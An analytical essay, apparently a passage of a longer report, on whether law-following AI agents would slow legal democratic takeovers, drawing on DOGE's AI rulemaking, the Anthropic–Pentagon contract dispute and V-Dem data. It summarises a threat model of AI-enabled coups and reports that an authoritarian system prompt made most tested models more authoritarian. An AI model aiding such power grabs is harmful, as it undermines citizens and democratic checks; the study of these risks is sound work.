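Current models seem to refuse for a mix of two reasons. They refuse to help with some power grabs that involve nothing illegal, which looks like a judgement about values. They also refuse to help people break bad rules, which looks more like respect for rules in general, since many of the rules that Pattison and colleagues used aren't laws. Anthropic's democracy measure doesn't separate the two reasons either. A model with a perfect score would refuse to help with coups and election tampering, which are crimes almost everywhere, but also with political surveillance, which can be lawful, as it was in Hungary when the justice minister approved the use of Pegasus.

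A refusal based on values can continue after the law changes, unlike one based on law. But it can also let a company override an elected government's instructions with its own idea of democracy. Hall takes this objection seriously and points out that a request to streamline content moderation could describe routine administration or censorship, and that the model often has too little information to tell which. He thinks models should at least learn to recognise what they are building, and that public institutions should decide when a model should refuse as a result.

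A model with both habits could refuse to help the government silence its critics and also refuse to help the critics break the new censorship law. That might still favour the critics on balance, because a government needs agents for thousands of tasks a day and its opponents need them for fewer. But a government has far more control over the models it uses. Whoever deploys a model usually writes its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any request. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in 17 models, found that an authoritarian system prompt made 15 of them more authoritarian. Hall doubts that refusals could stop a powerful official or the head of an AI company, since either could get round the model's limits.

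If he is right, a president whose agents still refused because of their values after the law had changed would have to persuade or force the developer to retrain them, or find another developer. That could take time and would involve people who might refuse or talk to the press. If the agents followed only the law, the president would not need the developer's help.

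## Whether AI makes legal takeovers faster

The slow legal route in the earlier model takes twelve months. Much of that time goes to lawyers looking for gaps in the law, legislators' staff writing bills, and officials learning new rules and carrying them out. If AI can do this work in days, opponents will have less time to respond, even though the leader still has to change the law. Law-following agents could shorten that time further, because they can start applying a new statute the moment it takes effect.

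### Where the time goes

| Stage | An earlier case | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weak points | Fidesz repealed Hungary's four-fifths rule on day 71 | Yes, but good lawyers are already fast |
| Drafting | Hungary's new constitution reached parliament on day 323 | Yes, by a lot |
| Winning votes | Poland's PiS never found the 72 votes it lacked | Only indirectly |
| Waiting periods | El Salvador's two-Assembly rule blocked any amendment until May 2024 | No |
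| Court challenges | Colombia's court took 171 days over Uribe's referendum | Only if the judges want it to |
| Staffing and enforcement | Hungary spread the removal of 274 judges over a year | Yes, probably more than any other stage |

Fidesz had capable lawyers and didn't need AI to notice the gap in Hungary's four-fifths rule. A badly advised leader would gain more from AI. For example, any competent legal assistant would have reminded Yoon to get his ministers' signatures and notify the National Assembly.

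An assistant can also supply legal arguments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, examines how US agencies might use language models. Ascher expects models to produce weak but superficially plausible legal arguments when users steer them that way, which is often all a legalistic autocrat needs. But he reports that a Claude model told to be candid generally declines to argue for plainly wrong legal positions.

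Faster drafting can also shorten the resistance window by letting a leader finish more of the work before the first public step. Fidesz was still writing its constitution months after it had begun to change the old one, which gave opponents time to organise. With AI, a party could write the constitution, the election law and the court reform before the election and introduce them all in its first week. If Fidesz had done this in 2010 and kept to the 35-day pace of its 2011 constitution, it could have finished by the end of that summer.

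AI cannot cast a vote in a legislature, but it might help a leader identify which legislators are wavering and what would win them over. Ermakoff's account of the Centre Party in 1933 suggests that a leader may need to persuade only a few. Persuading them still takes meetings, promises and time. Waiting periods are even harder to shorten, because if a rule requires an election between two votes, the second vote has to wait until after the election.

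AI can help both sides write their briefs faster, but judges decide when to rule. Delay usually helps whichever side is already getting its way. If AI speeds up the government but not the courts, more rulings will come too late to reverse anything, as the Constitutional Court's ruling on Hungary's judges did.

### A leader with better AI than everyone else

In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a stronger claim about speed. They expect future AI systems to surpass top human experts and think far faster, so that one system might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. A head of state could run a huge number of copies. They argue that these copies could plan how to win large majorities, form useful alliances, exploit loopholes and remove checks one at a time, with an innocent explanation ready for each step.

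The argument depends on the leader having exclusive access to AI systems. If everyone could use the same ones, rival groups could keep each other in check. Davidson and his co-authors think access could narrow because frontier models are so expensive to develop, because a government might merge the leading projects into one, and because companies will hold back their most dangerous systems. Even inside a company or a government project, a few senior people might have access to systems their own staff could not use.

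In one illustrative scenario, a head of state centralises AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He uses AI to watch the population and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents. Then he stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he has so much influence over public opinion that he can dissolve the legislature without serious opposition.

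Law-following agents would refuse to carry out the cyberattack, so the leader would lose his pretext for declaring an emergency. They might well write the campaign messages, which are legal in most countries. The landslides matter more than any time saved, because they could remove the leader's need to build a coalition. But the scenario is invented and isn't offered as evidence that AI can produce such majorities.

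Access to some of the strongest models narrowed for a time in 2026. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected customers and partners because of the model's hacking abilities. In May the US government was trying to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). So a few organisations could realistically have access to stronger models than the public does. In this case a company controlled access, and the government was among those seeking it.

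### AI-written law: plans and results

The United Arab Emirates has announced an AI programme that covers nearly every stage of lawmaking, though humans would still approve every law. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which aims to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) says the programme would cut the legislative cycle from months to weeks and link laws directly to government databases so that the state could enforce them "immediately".

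In January 2026 the government took a white paper on the programme to the World Economic Forum in Davos, and Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* still describes the programme as a vision. By June, officials had not issued the regulations needed to put the country's 2021 data protection law into practice, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE establishes federal authority for artificial intelligence and data* (2026). Slow drafting is unlikely to be the main reason for a delay of more than four years. The UAE is also a poor guide to democracies, because it is a federation of monarchies whose rulers don't have to win votes and whose national council can only advise on laws.

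The United States offers a better test, though of regulations rather than statutes. Federal agencies write regulations under powers Congress has already given them, so a president doesn't need legislators to change one. The delay comes from drafting, public comment and lawsuits. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk, planned to use an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* reported that DOGE wanted to eliminate half of them by January 2026.

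At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the tool helped make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that DOGE told HUD's staff the tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent. Staff who disagreed with a deletion had to explain why in a spreadsheet. DOGE also estimated that reviewing more than 100,000 public comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was unrealistic because such reviews often took weeks. It is unclear whether HUD has changed any rule on the tool's advice.

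The Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini write rules. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. When ProPublica reported on the plan, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it.

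Deregulation as a whole fell far short of DOGE's target of deleting 100,000 rules. The administration counted 646 deregulatory actions in its first eight months. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that only 218 of them changed the federal code, and that most of these changes removed rules for obsolete programmes. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) counted at least 17 deregulatory actions by 18 March 2026 that were big enough to affect the economy by $100 million or more. These counts can't be compared directly with DOGE's target, because a single action can delete many rules, and they don't record which actions involved AI. Still, if drafting had been the main obstacle, a tool that removed most of the drafting work should have led to more deregulation.

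Legal procedure seems to have been a larger obstacle. An agency has to write a new rule to remove an old one, and the administration's attempts to skip public comment have had limited results, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump slashed rulemaking in 2025. The hard part starts in 2026*. Agencies must also respond to every significant comment, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. Ascher therefore argues that the number of people available to check AI output should limit how much of it an agency uses. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but checking the rule against every relevant decision could take as long as doing the research from scratch.

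AI can make court review riskier for a government. Judges ask whether an agency reasoned from the evidence to its decision, and an official may be unable to explain how a model reached that decision. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, makes this point in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), and expects heavy reliance on AI to bring more scrutiny from judges rather than more cuts.

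This evidence is reassuring only for countries where courts still reject badly reasoned rules. An autocrat who has replaced the judges need not worry about that, and "good enough" drafting may suffice. Drafting errors will also matter less as models improve. AI drafting would save the most time in a situation like Fidesz's in 2011, when it had a disciplined supermajority and faced a weakened court.

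### Enforcement on the first day

A new law has little effect until someone carries it out. Human officials have to read it, wait for guidance, change their forms and sometimes hire staff. Some resign or delay the work. A government that distrusts its officials can replace them, but only slowly. About a year into Trump's second term, during a deliberate effort to shrink the workforce, the Transportation Department had lost a net 4,000 or so of its 57,000 employees, about 7 percent.

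Law-following agents could enforce a new law without being replaced or retrained. Suppose a parliament passes a law that cancels the registration of any charity with foreign donors. With human staff, the ministry might need six months to set up an office, go through 20,000 sets of accounts and send out notices. During that time charities could sue, move their money or find new donors. With agents that track current law and can read the accounts, the ministry could send every notice on the morning the law took effect. It would need the cooperation only of whoever switched the agents on.

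A cruder version of this has already happened. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters each, whether National Endowment for the Humanities grants counted as diversity programmes, which officials wanted to eliminate. Government Executive reports that this came out through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. A few people with a chatbot did work that would once have needed a team of reviewers, without those reviewers' expertise or reluctance.

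By making existing laws easier to enforce, AI can also make new ones unnecessary. Forethought notes that governments often hold legal powers they barely use because they lack the staff. AI could let a leader use these powers fully against opponents. Even where the law forbids singling people out for their politics, a leader could order AI agents to enforce every minor rule against everybody and then have loyal officials waive the penalties for friends. Each agent would receive only an order to apply the law evenly.

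AI agents can't enforce every statute instantly, because many are too vague to apply until someone writes detailed regulations, as with the UAE's data protection law. Some measures also require appointing people, such as new judges. And agents that apply a statute at once should also stop at once when a court suspends it. Fast enforcement therefore helps whoever controls the most recent valid legal decision, which may be the opposition while courts are independent, but is always the leader once the leader controls both parliament and the courts.

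### Any lawful use

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether the law should be the only limit on a government's AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that these limits were in Anthropic's contract, and that the constitution it publishes for Claude played no role.

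Talks collapsed in late February, and on the 27th the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting*). No American company had received that label before. Other model makers accepted the Pentagon's standard.

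The Pentagon argued, with some force, that a private company should not dictate how the government uses technology, and that the armed forces could not rely on a supplier that might withdraw over its "ideological" views on safety. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. Anthropic argued that, to the extent mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Where it is legal, a leader who wanted it would not have to change the law first, and so would avoid the delay, publicity and coalition-building that changing the law involves.

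Depending on how its wording is read, OpenAI's contract with the Department of War may permit more if the law or Pentagon policy changes. It allows "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the models run only in the cloud, where the company can check how the military uses them. According to the text OpenAI published, the contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing (*Two quotes from the OpenAI DoW AMA*). *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues instead that the permitted purposes change when the Pentagon's directives do. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* also doubts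 OpenAI's reading, and stresses that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it likes, but not statutes.

The two readings differ in whose consent a leader would need.

| What limits the agent | What the government needs to lift the limit |
|---|---|
| A use that the contract excludes by name | The supplier's agreement, or another supplier |
| The law as it stood at signing | The supplier's agreement, or another supplier |
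| The law in force on the day | A new statute |
| The department's own policy | A decision inside the department |

Only a new statute requires legislators to vote. A law-following agent that treats department policy as law would give opponents almost no protection, because the official who wants the forbidden act may also be able to permit it. An exclusion by name is the only limit in the table that would clearly still apply after the law changes.

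The obstacle posed by law-following AI may not last long if another supplier will do the work. Outlook Business reported in *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* that the Pentagon intended to finish winding down its use of Anthropic's products by 30 September, about seven months after Hegseth's decision. According to Abiri, the Pentagon kept using Claude to help identify targets in Iran during the first weeks because Claude was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. Replacing a supplier can therefore take about as long as replacing officials. But before the replacement was complete, the government could already ask a rival to do what Anthropic would not.

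Courts gave Anthropic some protection. In March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, and on 27 August she blocked it permanently, finding that the government had violated administrative law and the company's rights to free speech and due process (MeriTalk). The ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. About a week later, a Pentagon official said that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. In a separate case, Anthropic was challenging another designation made under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

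The clearest benefit of the exclusions was publicity. Because a supplier refused, the public learned what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, and a court examined how the Pentagon treated the company. If every supplier had agreed to any lawful use from the start, the government might later have decided to use AI for mass surveillance without involving anyone outside it.

### What AI can do for opponents

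Opponents can use AI too. A model could have summarised Fidesz's thousands of pages of new law overnight, compared each bill with the law it replaced and flagged the clause that removed a tenth of Hungary's judges. Models already do similar tasks for governments. Government Executive quotes the law professor Cary Coglianese, who recalls that contractors used to photocopy public comments and cut them up to sort them, a job that software now does quickly and fairly well.

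Opponents could also use AI to draft a legal challenge to every doubtful law, instead of only the two or three they can afford to challenge. US agencies must answer significant comments on a proposed rule, so opponents could use AI to find many more real objections that the agency would have to answer. Law-following agents would have no reason to refuse this work, because it is legal. Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with legislatures as well as the executive, which would help an opposition party with few staff.

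These gains mostly come at the start of resistance, when people need to understand what is happening. After that they have to persuade judges, win over legislators, strike or wait for an election, and AI doesn't speed up any of these much. When El Salvador's Assembly allowed indefinite re-election in one evening, an instant analysis of the bill would have given opponents a few hours to act. A government gains more directly because it can put AI agents to work in its own offices without persuading anyone.

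The government also benefits from making many changes at once. Zerzan told his Transportation Department colleagues, "We're flooding the zone," referring to regulations. A leader could do the same with constitutional changes. AI would let opponents read 40 bills in a day, but the public would still struggle to rally against more than a few of them, and a court can hear only a limited number of cases in a month.

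### The model with a shorter window

Suppose the slow legal route takes twelve months: three months of drafting between public steps, one month to win the votes, four months of compulsory waiting and four months of enforcement. AI cuts drafting and enforcement to half a month each but doesn't shorten the other steps, so the window W falls to six months. If r, the monthly rate of successful resistance, stays at 0.05, the chance of stopping the takeover falls from 45 to 26 percent. All these numbers are assumptions.

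| Legal route | r | W in months | q | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.05 | 12 | 0 | 45% |
| AI speeds up the leader only | 0.05 | 6 | 0 | 26% |
| Resistance also becomes 50% faster | 0.075 | 6 | 0 | 36% |
| Resistance also becomes twice as fast | 0.10 | 6 | 0 | 45% |
| A flood of bills overwhelms opponents | 0.03 | 6 | 0 | 16% |
| Votes uncertain | 0.05 | 6 | 30% | 48% |
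| Votes uncertain, but AI helps win them | 0.05 | 6 | 15% | 37% |

A faster takeover leaves opponents worse off unless resistance speeds up as much. If the window halves, r has to double. Doubling seems optimistic, since much of resistance depends on how fast people can act, but r is likely to increase somewhat, so the true figure may be between 26 and 45 percent.

Law-following AI therefore provides less protection. Closing the route through AI henchmen raises the chance of stopping the leader by 40 percentage points when the legal route takes twelve months, but by only 21 points when it takes six.

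A shorter takeover can also end before an election. Suppose an election in month nine gives opponents an extra 25 percent chance of removing the leader. The twelve-month takeover then fails 59 percent of the time. The six-month takeover's failure rate stays at 26 percent because it ends before the vote.

AI would reduce opponents' chance of stopping a takeover most in countries without compulsory waiting periods. Without the four months of waiting, opponents would originally have had eight months to stop the takeover and a 33 percent chance of succeeding. AI would cut their time to two months and their chance to 10 percent. The waiting period helps opponents more after AI has sped up everything else. It adds 12 percentage points to their chance when the rest of the process takes eight months, and 16 when the rest takes two.

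## How the cases compare with the wider record of democratic decline

In three of the six countries described so far, the leader got the legal change he most needed, each time within ten months of the first public step towards it.

| Country | Days to the decisive step | Votes in parliament | Who could have blocked it | Illegal acts by the leader's side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | 51, to the Enabling Act | A narrow majority, then two thirds with the Centre's help | The Centre together with a smaller party | Many, including SA violence | Dictatorship |
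| Hungary, 2010–11 | 287, to the new constitution | 263 of 386 | Nobody in parliament, and the court only in part | Few, though the EU's court found age discrimination | 16 years in power, then defeat |
| El Salvador, 2021 | 125, to the ruling on re-election | 56 of 84 | The constitutional judges | Removal of those judges without a hearing | Second term, then no limit on terms |
| Poland, 2015–16 | About 390, to control of the Tribunal | 235 of 460 | The Tribunal and President Duda | Refusal to publish rulings | Defeat after eight years |
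| Colombia, 2008–10 | Never (the court ended the attempt after 436) | Majorities in both houses | The Constitutional Court | Oversized donations and illegal wiretaps | Uribe left office |
| South Korea, 2024 | Never (martial law lasted six hours) | A minority | The Assembly, soldiers and police | Martial law itself | Removal and a life sentence, under appeal |

These counts start with a step towards the change itself, such as the announcement of an enabling act in Germany or the repeal of the four-fifths rule in Hungary, so they are shorter than the earlier counts, which started with Hitler's appointment and Fidesz's election victory.

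Hitler, Orbán and Bukele all ended up with two thirds of the votes in the legislature. Before taking the decisive step, each also weakened whoever was most likely to refuse. Hitler's police locked up the Communist deputies, Fidesz cut back the Constitutional Court's powers, and Bukele's party replaced the judges. Uribe and Yoon each needed something from a body they did not control, and both failed. PiS partly succeeded. It captured the Constitutional Tribunal with an ordinary majority, but it never had the votes to rewrite the electoral rules, and it lost an election held under them.

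Both successful and failed takeover attempts broke the law. Hitler's side did so constantly and succeeded, whereas Yoon's attempt failed after a single violation. How long an attempt took is also a poor guide to whether it succeeded. The attempts in Colombia and Poland took longest, but mainly because a court obstructed them. Counting the delay and the court as two independent obstacles would therefore overstate the case for law-following AI.

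### How V-Dem measures decline

Six cases are too few to show what usually happens. The largest collection of data on the question comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate things like election fairness and press freedom, and V-Dem combines their ratings into scores from 0 to 1.

V-Dem's researchers call a sustained decline an episode of autocratization. An episode starts when a country's electoral democracy score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score stops falling for five years or clearly starts to rise. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 over five years counts as an episode dated from the first drop, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.73 followed by a recovery does not count.

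*Global Challenges to Democracy* describes an objection to the ratings from Little and Meng (2024), who argue that experts' standards may shift over time, so a country's score could fall even if little has changed there. This is a serious worry about small changes in recent years. It matters less for judging whether a democracy broke down, because more of the evidence for that is visible to everyone.

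### How often a declining democracy survives

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, found 96 episodes of democratic decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2019. Democracy survived in only 19 (23 percent) of the 84 episodes that had ended. In the others, the country became an autocracy. The episodes lasted 4.7 years on average, not counting any years after democracy broke down.

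Opponents therefore usually had years rather than weeks, but most of that time did not come from legal delay. Fidesz had its new constitution within a year of winning power, while V-Dem dates the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018. Fidesz spent the years in between using its new powers to fill posts, put pressure on the press and win elections on unfair terms.

These figures also allow a rough check on the earlier model's assumption that the monthly rate of successful resistance, r, was 0.05. At that rate, opponents with 57 months would succeed about 94 percent of the time. For them to succeed only 23 percent of the time, r would have to be about 0.0045, less than a tenth of the assumed value.

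| Legal route | r = 0.05 | r = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5% | 0.5% |
| Twelve months | 45% | 5% |
| Twelve months, with a 30% chance of never getting the votes | 62% | 34% |

With the lower rate, eleven extra months are worth about 5 percentage points to opponents instead of 40, while the need for votes still adds nearly 30. If resistance is usually this weak, most of the protection comes from the chance that the leader can't get the votes, and little comes from the delay.

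I would not put the lower figure straight into the model, because three features of the data push the estimate of r down. An episode starts with the first small drop in a score, when few people have noticed anything to resist. Many episodes ended in military coups, which no legislative timetable could have slowed. Takeovers that opponents stopped early may be missing from the count because they never moved the score by 0.10. Still, 0.05 now looks optimistic for an average country.

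Boese and colleagues also found that democracy was more likely to survive where courts were independent and the executive obeyed them, and where the country had a longer history of democracy. Oversight by the legislature made no detectable difference once a decline had started. They make no firm causal claims, since independent courts might survive because a leader is weak. But the pattern fits the six cases, in which control of the constitutional court mattered so much. The finding on legislatures doesn't show that seats are unimportant, because it concerns how well a legislature scrutinises the government, not how many votes a leader is short of a constitutional majority.

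### The newest figures

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 44 countries in democratic decline at the end of 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of them (54 percent) are no longer democracies. V-Dem identified the decline in eight of the other 13 only in its last two reports, so the final share that stop being democracies is likely to be higher.

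The most common methods often need little or no new law. Censorship of the media has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries, and repression of civil society groups in 30. About half the governments have weakened checks and balances or interfered with elections. Having to change the law first hinders attacks on courts and elections more than it hinders pressure on newspapers and charities.

The United States is the clearest recent example of rapid decline. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the country, which also covers courts and checks on the executive, fell by 24 percent in 2025. Nord and colleagues report that other countries in the current wave of decline typically took about a decade to fall so far. They blame mainly executive overreach, and they find that the score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in one year, while the scores for elections had not yet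 fallen. If they are right, a president can do a good deal of damage by issuing orders, without new legislation.

### Why recoveries are weak evidence for delay

Defenders could point to more encouraging numbers. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that almost half of all declines since 1900 turned into recoveries, and that the share has risen since the mid-1990s. The next table compares the paper's counts with the survival figures, the more recent of which comes from *U-turns*, a January 2025 policy brief from the V-Dem Institute. All four rows exclude episodes that were still ongoing.

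| What happened | Period | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democracy declined but did not break down | 1900–2019 | 19 of 84 | 23% |
| A democracy declined but did not break down | 1994–2023 | 8 of 49 | 16% |
| Any country declined and then recovered | 1900–2022 | 98 of 204 | 48% |
| Any country declined and then recovered | Since the mid-1990s | 32 of 46 | 70% |

A later count by Nord (2025) puts the overall share of recoveries at 52 percent, with 102 recoveries in 198 episodes.

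The two sets of figures are compatible because recovery usually comes after democracy has broken down. Of the 98 recoveries, 44 began in democracies, and in 39 of those the country spent some time as an autocracy first. In those 39 cases, the resistance window had closed and opponents had failed before democracy returned, so the recovery can't be credited to the months that a leader spent getting a bill through parliament.

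Many of the recoveries also have nothing to do with law. A large group of them are European countries that regained democracy after being liberated from Nazi Germany and its allies. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that the count mixes these cases with military coups and with elected leaders who gathered too much power. They also found that in 36 of the 68 recoveries that brought a country back to roughly its old score, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end.

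Even if a country recovered after a slow legal takeover, the delay may not have contributed to the recovery, because a country with independent courts and strong parties is likely both to slow a leader down and to recover afterwards. To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would need to compare similar countries in which one leader had to wait for a legal change and the other did not. V-Dem's episodes are based on experts' scores and do not record how long a leader waited for votes, courts or referendums.

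The definition of recovery also matters. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues count a recovery if it begins within five years after the decline stops. They acknowledge that this limit is arbitrary but consider it reasonable because it usually leaves time for an election.

Recent recoveries have not lasted either. Bianchi and colleagues find that nearly 90 percent of countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to hold their new level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi managed it, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. One reason is that the previous government's laws and appointees remain in place, as they did in Poland. Another is that new governments come to like the powers they inherit. Even a judgment that a democracy has survived a decline is provisional. In January 2025 the V-Dem Institute listed the United States among the democracies that had recently done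 so, but by the end of that year its score was falling faster than almost any other country's. Kaufman (2025) describes the United States as a "recovering backslider" whose recovery under Joe Biden gave way to a second round of attacks on its institutions.

The timing of past recoveries does help the defenders. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped after about four years on average and reversed after about six, which is roughly one electoral cycle. After ten years, recovery has been almost unknown, and Bolivia is the only possible exception. This supports the earlier point that a legal delay helps most when it preserves a fair election while recovery is still realistic. If Magyar's government restores Hungary's democracy to its level before 2010, it will have done so after 16 years, which V-Dem's researchers had considered close to impossible.

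### How many voters punish an undemocratic candidate

Visibility makes a takeover harder only if people react to what they see. Most Americans tell pollsters they value democracy, but Graham and Svolik (2020) argue in *Democracy in America* that such surveys overstate this support, because people give up nothing by saying so. They asked instead what voters would give up for democracy.

In the main experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of invented candidates who differed in party, policies and background. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party, closing polling stations in areas that supported their opponents, or prosecuting critical journalists. Because the researchers assigned these positions at random, they could measure how many votes candidates lost by taking each one.

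On average, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7 percent of the vote. That average includes pairs of candidates who differed little in other ways. When Graham and Svolik considered only pairs resembling real American elections, with the usual differences of party and policy, the loss fell to 3.5 percent. Voters who felt strongly about their party or its policies were the least willing to switch.

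Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 race for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter on the eve of the vote, after many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared the postal votes with those cast on the day. Gianforte won, and they concluded from the two studies that the American public is a very limited check on undemocratic politicians.

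A loss of 3.5 percent would have defeated Erdoğan's 2017 referendum, which passed by 51 to 49, but would have made no difference to Bukele, who won about 85 percent. So visibility hurts leaders most in evenly divided countries, where they also tend to lack a supermajority, and least where they are popular enough to get one.

The experiment probably overstates how often voters would reject undemocratic positions in practice, because it described each one in plain words. In Hungary, the government presented a lower retirement age as pension policy, and voters had to work out for themselves that it would remove a tenth of the judges. On the other hand, the experiment measured the response to a single position, and a leader who takes over a country has to do many undemocratic things.

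Svolik and other co-authors later ran similar experiments in seven European countries, including Poland. *In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023) reports that tolerance for undemocratic candidates was found mostly among supporters of the illiberal right and people with little interest in politics. This makes it less likely that the original result is peculiar to the United States, though the size of the penalty varies by country and party.

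In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Yale University's account of the American research, Svolik said that nobody should be surprised when voters in younger democracies such as Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela fail to stop an aspiring autocrat. Hungarians have since stopped theirs, but it is doubtful that the published laws were the reason. Magyar's rise began with a scandal over a pardon. This is fairly typical. According to the V-Dem Institute, leaders who try and fail to end a democracy have usually made a bad mistake, such as wrecking the economy or letting corruption at the top come to light. Delay therefore helps even if nobody reads the bills, because it gives the leader more time to make such a mistake while voters can still act on it.

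### Using the time well

Opponents can also waste the time they get. The political scientist Laura Gamboa compared Colombia under Uribe with Venezuela under Hugo Chávez in *Resisting Backsliding* (2022). Both presidents were popular and tried to weaken the courts and legislatures that constrained them. Gamboa argues that their opponents' actions largely explain why Chávez succeeded and Uribe did not.

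Chávez's opponents tried to force him out before his term ended, but each attempt failed and left them weaker. In April 2002 a coup removed him for about two days, and afterwards he could purge the army and present the purge as self-defence. A strike that winter shut down much of the state oil company, after which he could replace thousands of oil workers. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, so his supporters held every seat in the National Assembly and he could change the law without winning anybody over.

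Uribe's opponents mostly worked within the institutions. They kept their seats in Congress, where they were outnumbered, and used the rules of procedure to slow the referendum bill down and put its irregularities on the record. Uribe's supporters then had to hurry, and made mistakes. On Gamboa's account, some of the flaws for which the Constitutional Court struck the law down existed because this minority had spent a year making the bill hard to pass.

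Venezuela's opposition arguably had less to work with. Chávez had rewritten the constitution in his first year and had oil money to spend, so working through the institutions may have looked hopeless. Gamboa replies that the opposition still had allies in the courts, the army and the oil company in the early years, and lost them through risky attempts to remove him. Her argument fits the finding of Cleary and Öztürk (2022), cited by the V-Dem Institute, that trying to remove such a leader by irregular means is the approach most likely to end in democratic breakdown. The institute recommends forming broad electoral coalitions early and defending courts and election authorities. It warns that mass protests have helped in many countries but can also provoke more repression.

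Law-following agents would fit Gamboa's advice surprisingly well. Agents in the Venezuelan army would have refused to help with the 2002 coup, and on her account that refusal would have helped Chávez's opponents. They would not have prevented the boycott, which was legal and probably the most damaging mistake of the three.

### What the record leaves out

Germany, Hungary and the other four countries are famous because of how their cases turned out. A leader who gave up on a third term after learning from his lawyers that he would need forty more votes would not appear in these histories or in V-Dem's episodes, even though legal requirements work best on leaders like him.

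There could be many such people. Boese and colleagues find that democracies not already in decline began to decline in only about 2 percent of years. Perhaps constitutions deter most leaders who would otherwise attempt a takeover, or perhaps most leaders never want to. The figure fits both explanations, so deterrence may be the largest benefit of requiring leaders to change the law, but nobody has measured it.

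No leader has attempted a takeover with a state staffed by AI agents. Every rate given here comes from governments run by people, some of whom leaked, stalled or resigned over legal orders. The 23 percent already reflects their reluctance. If law-following agents replaced people, r might be higher than the historical figure until the law changed, and lower afterwards.
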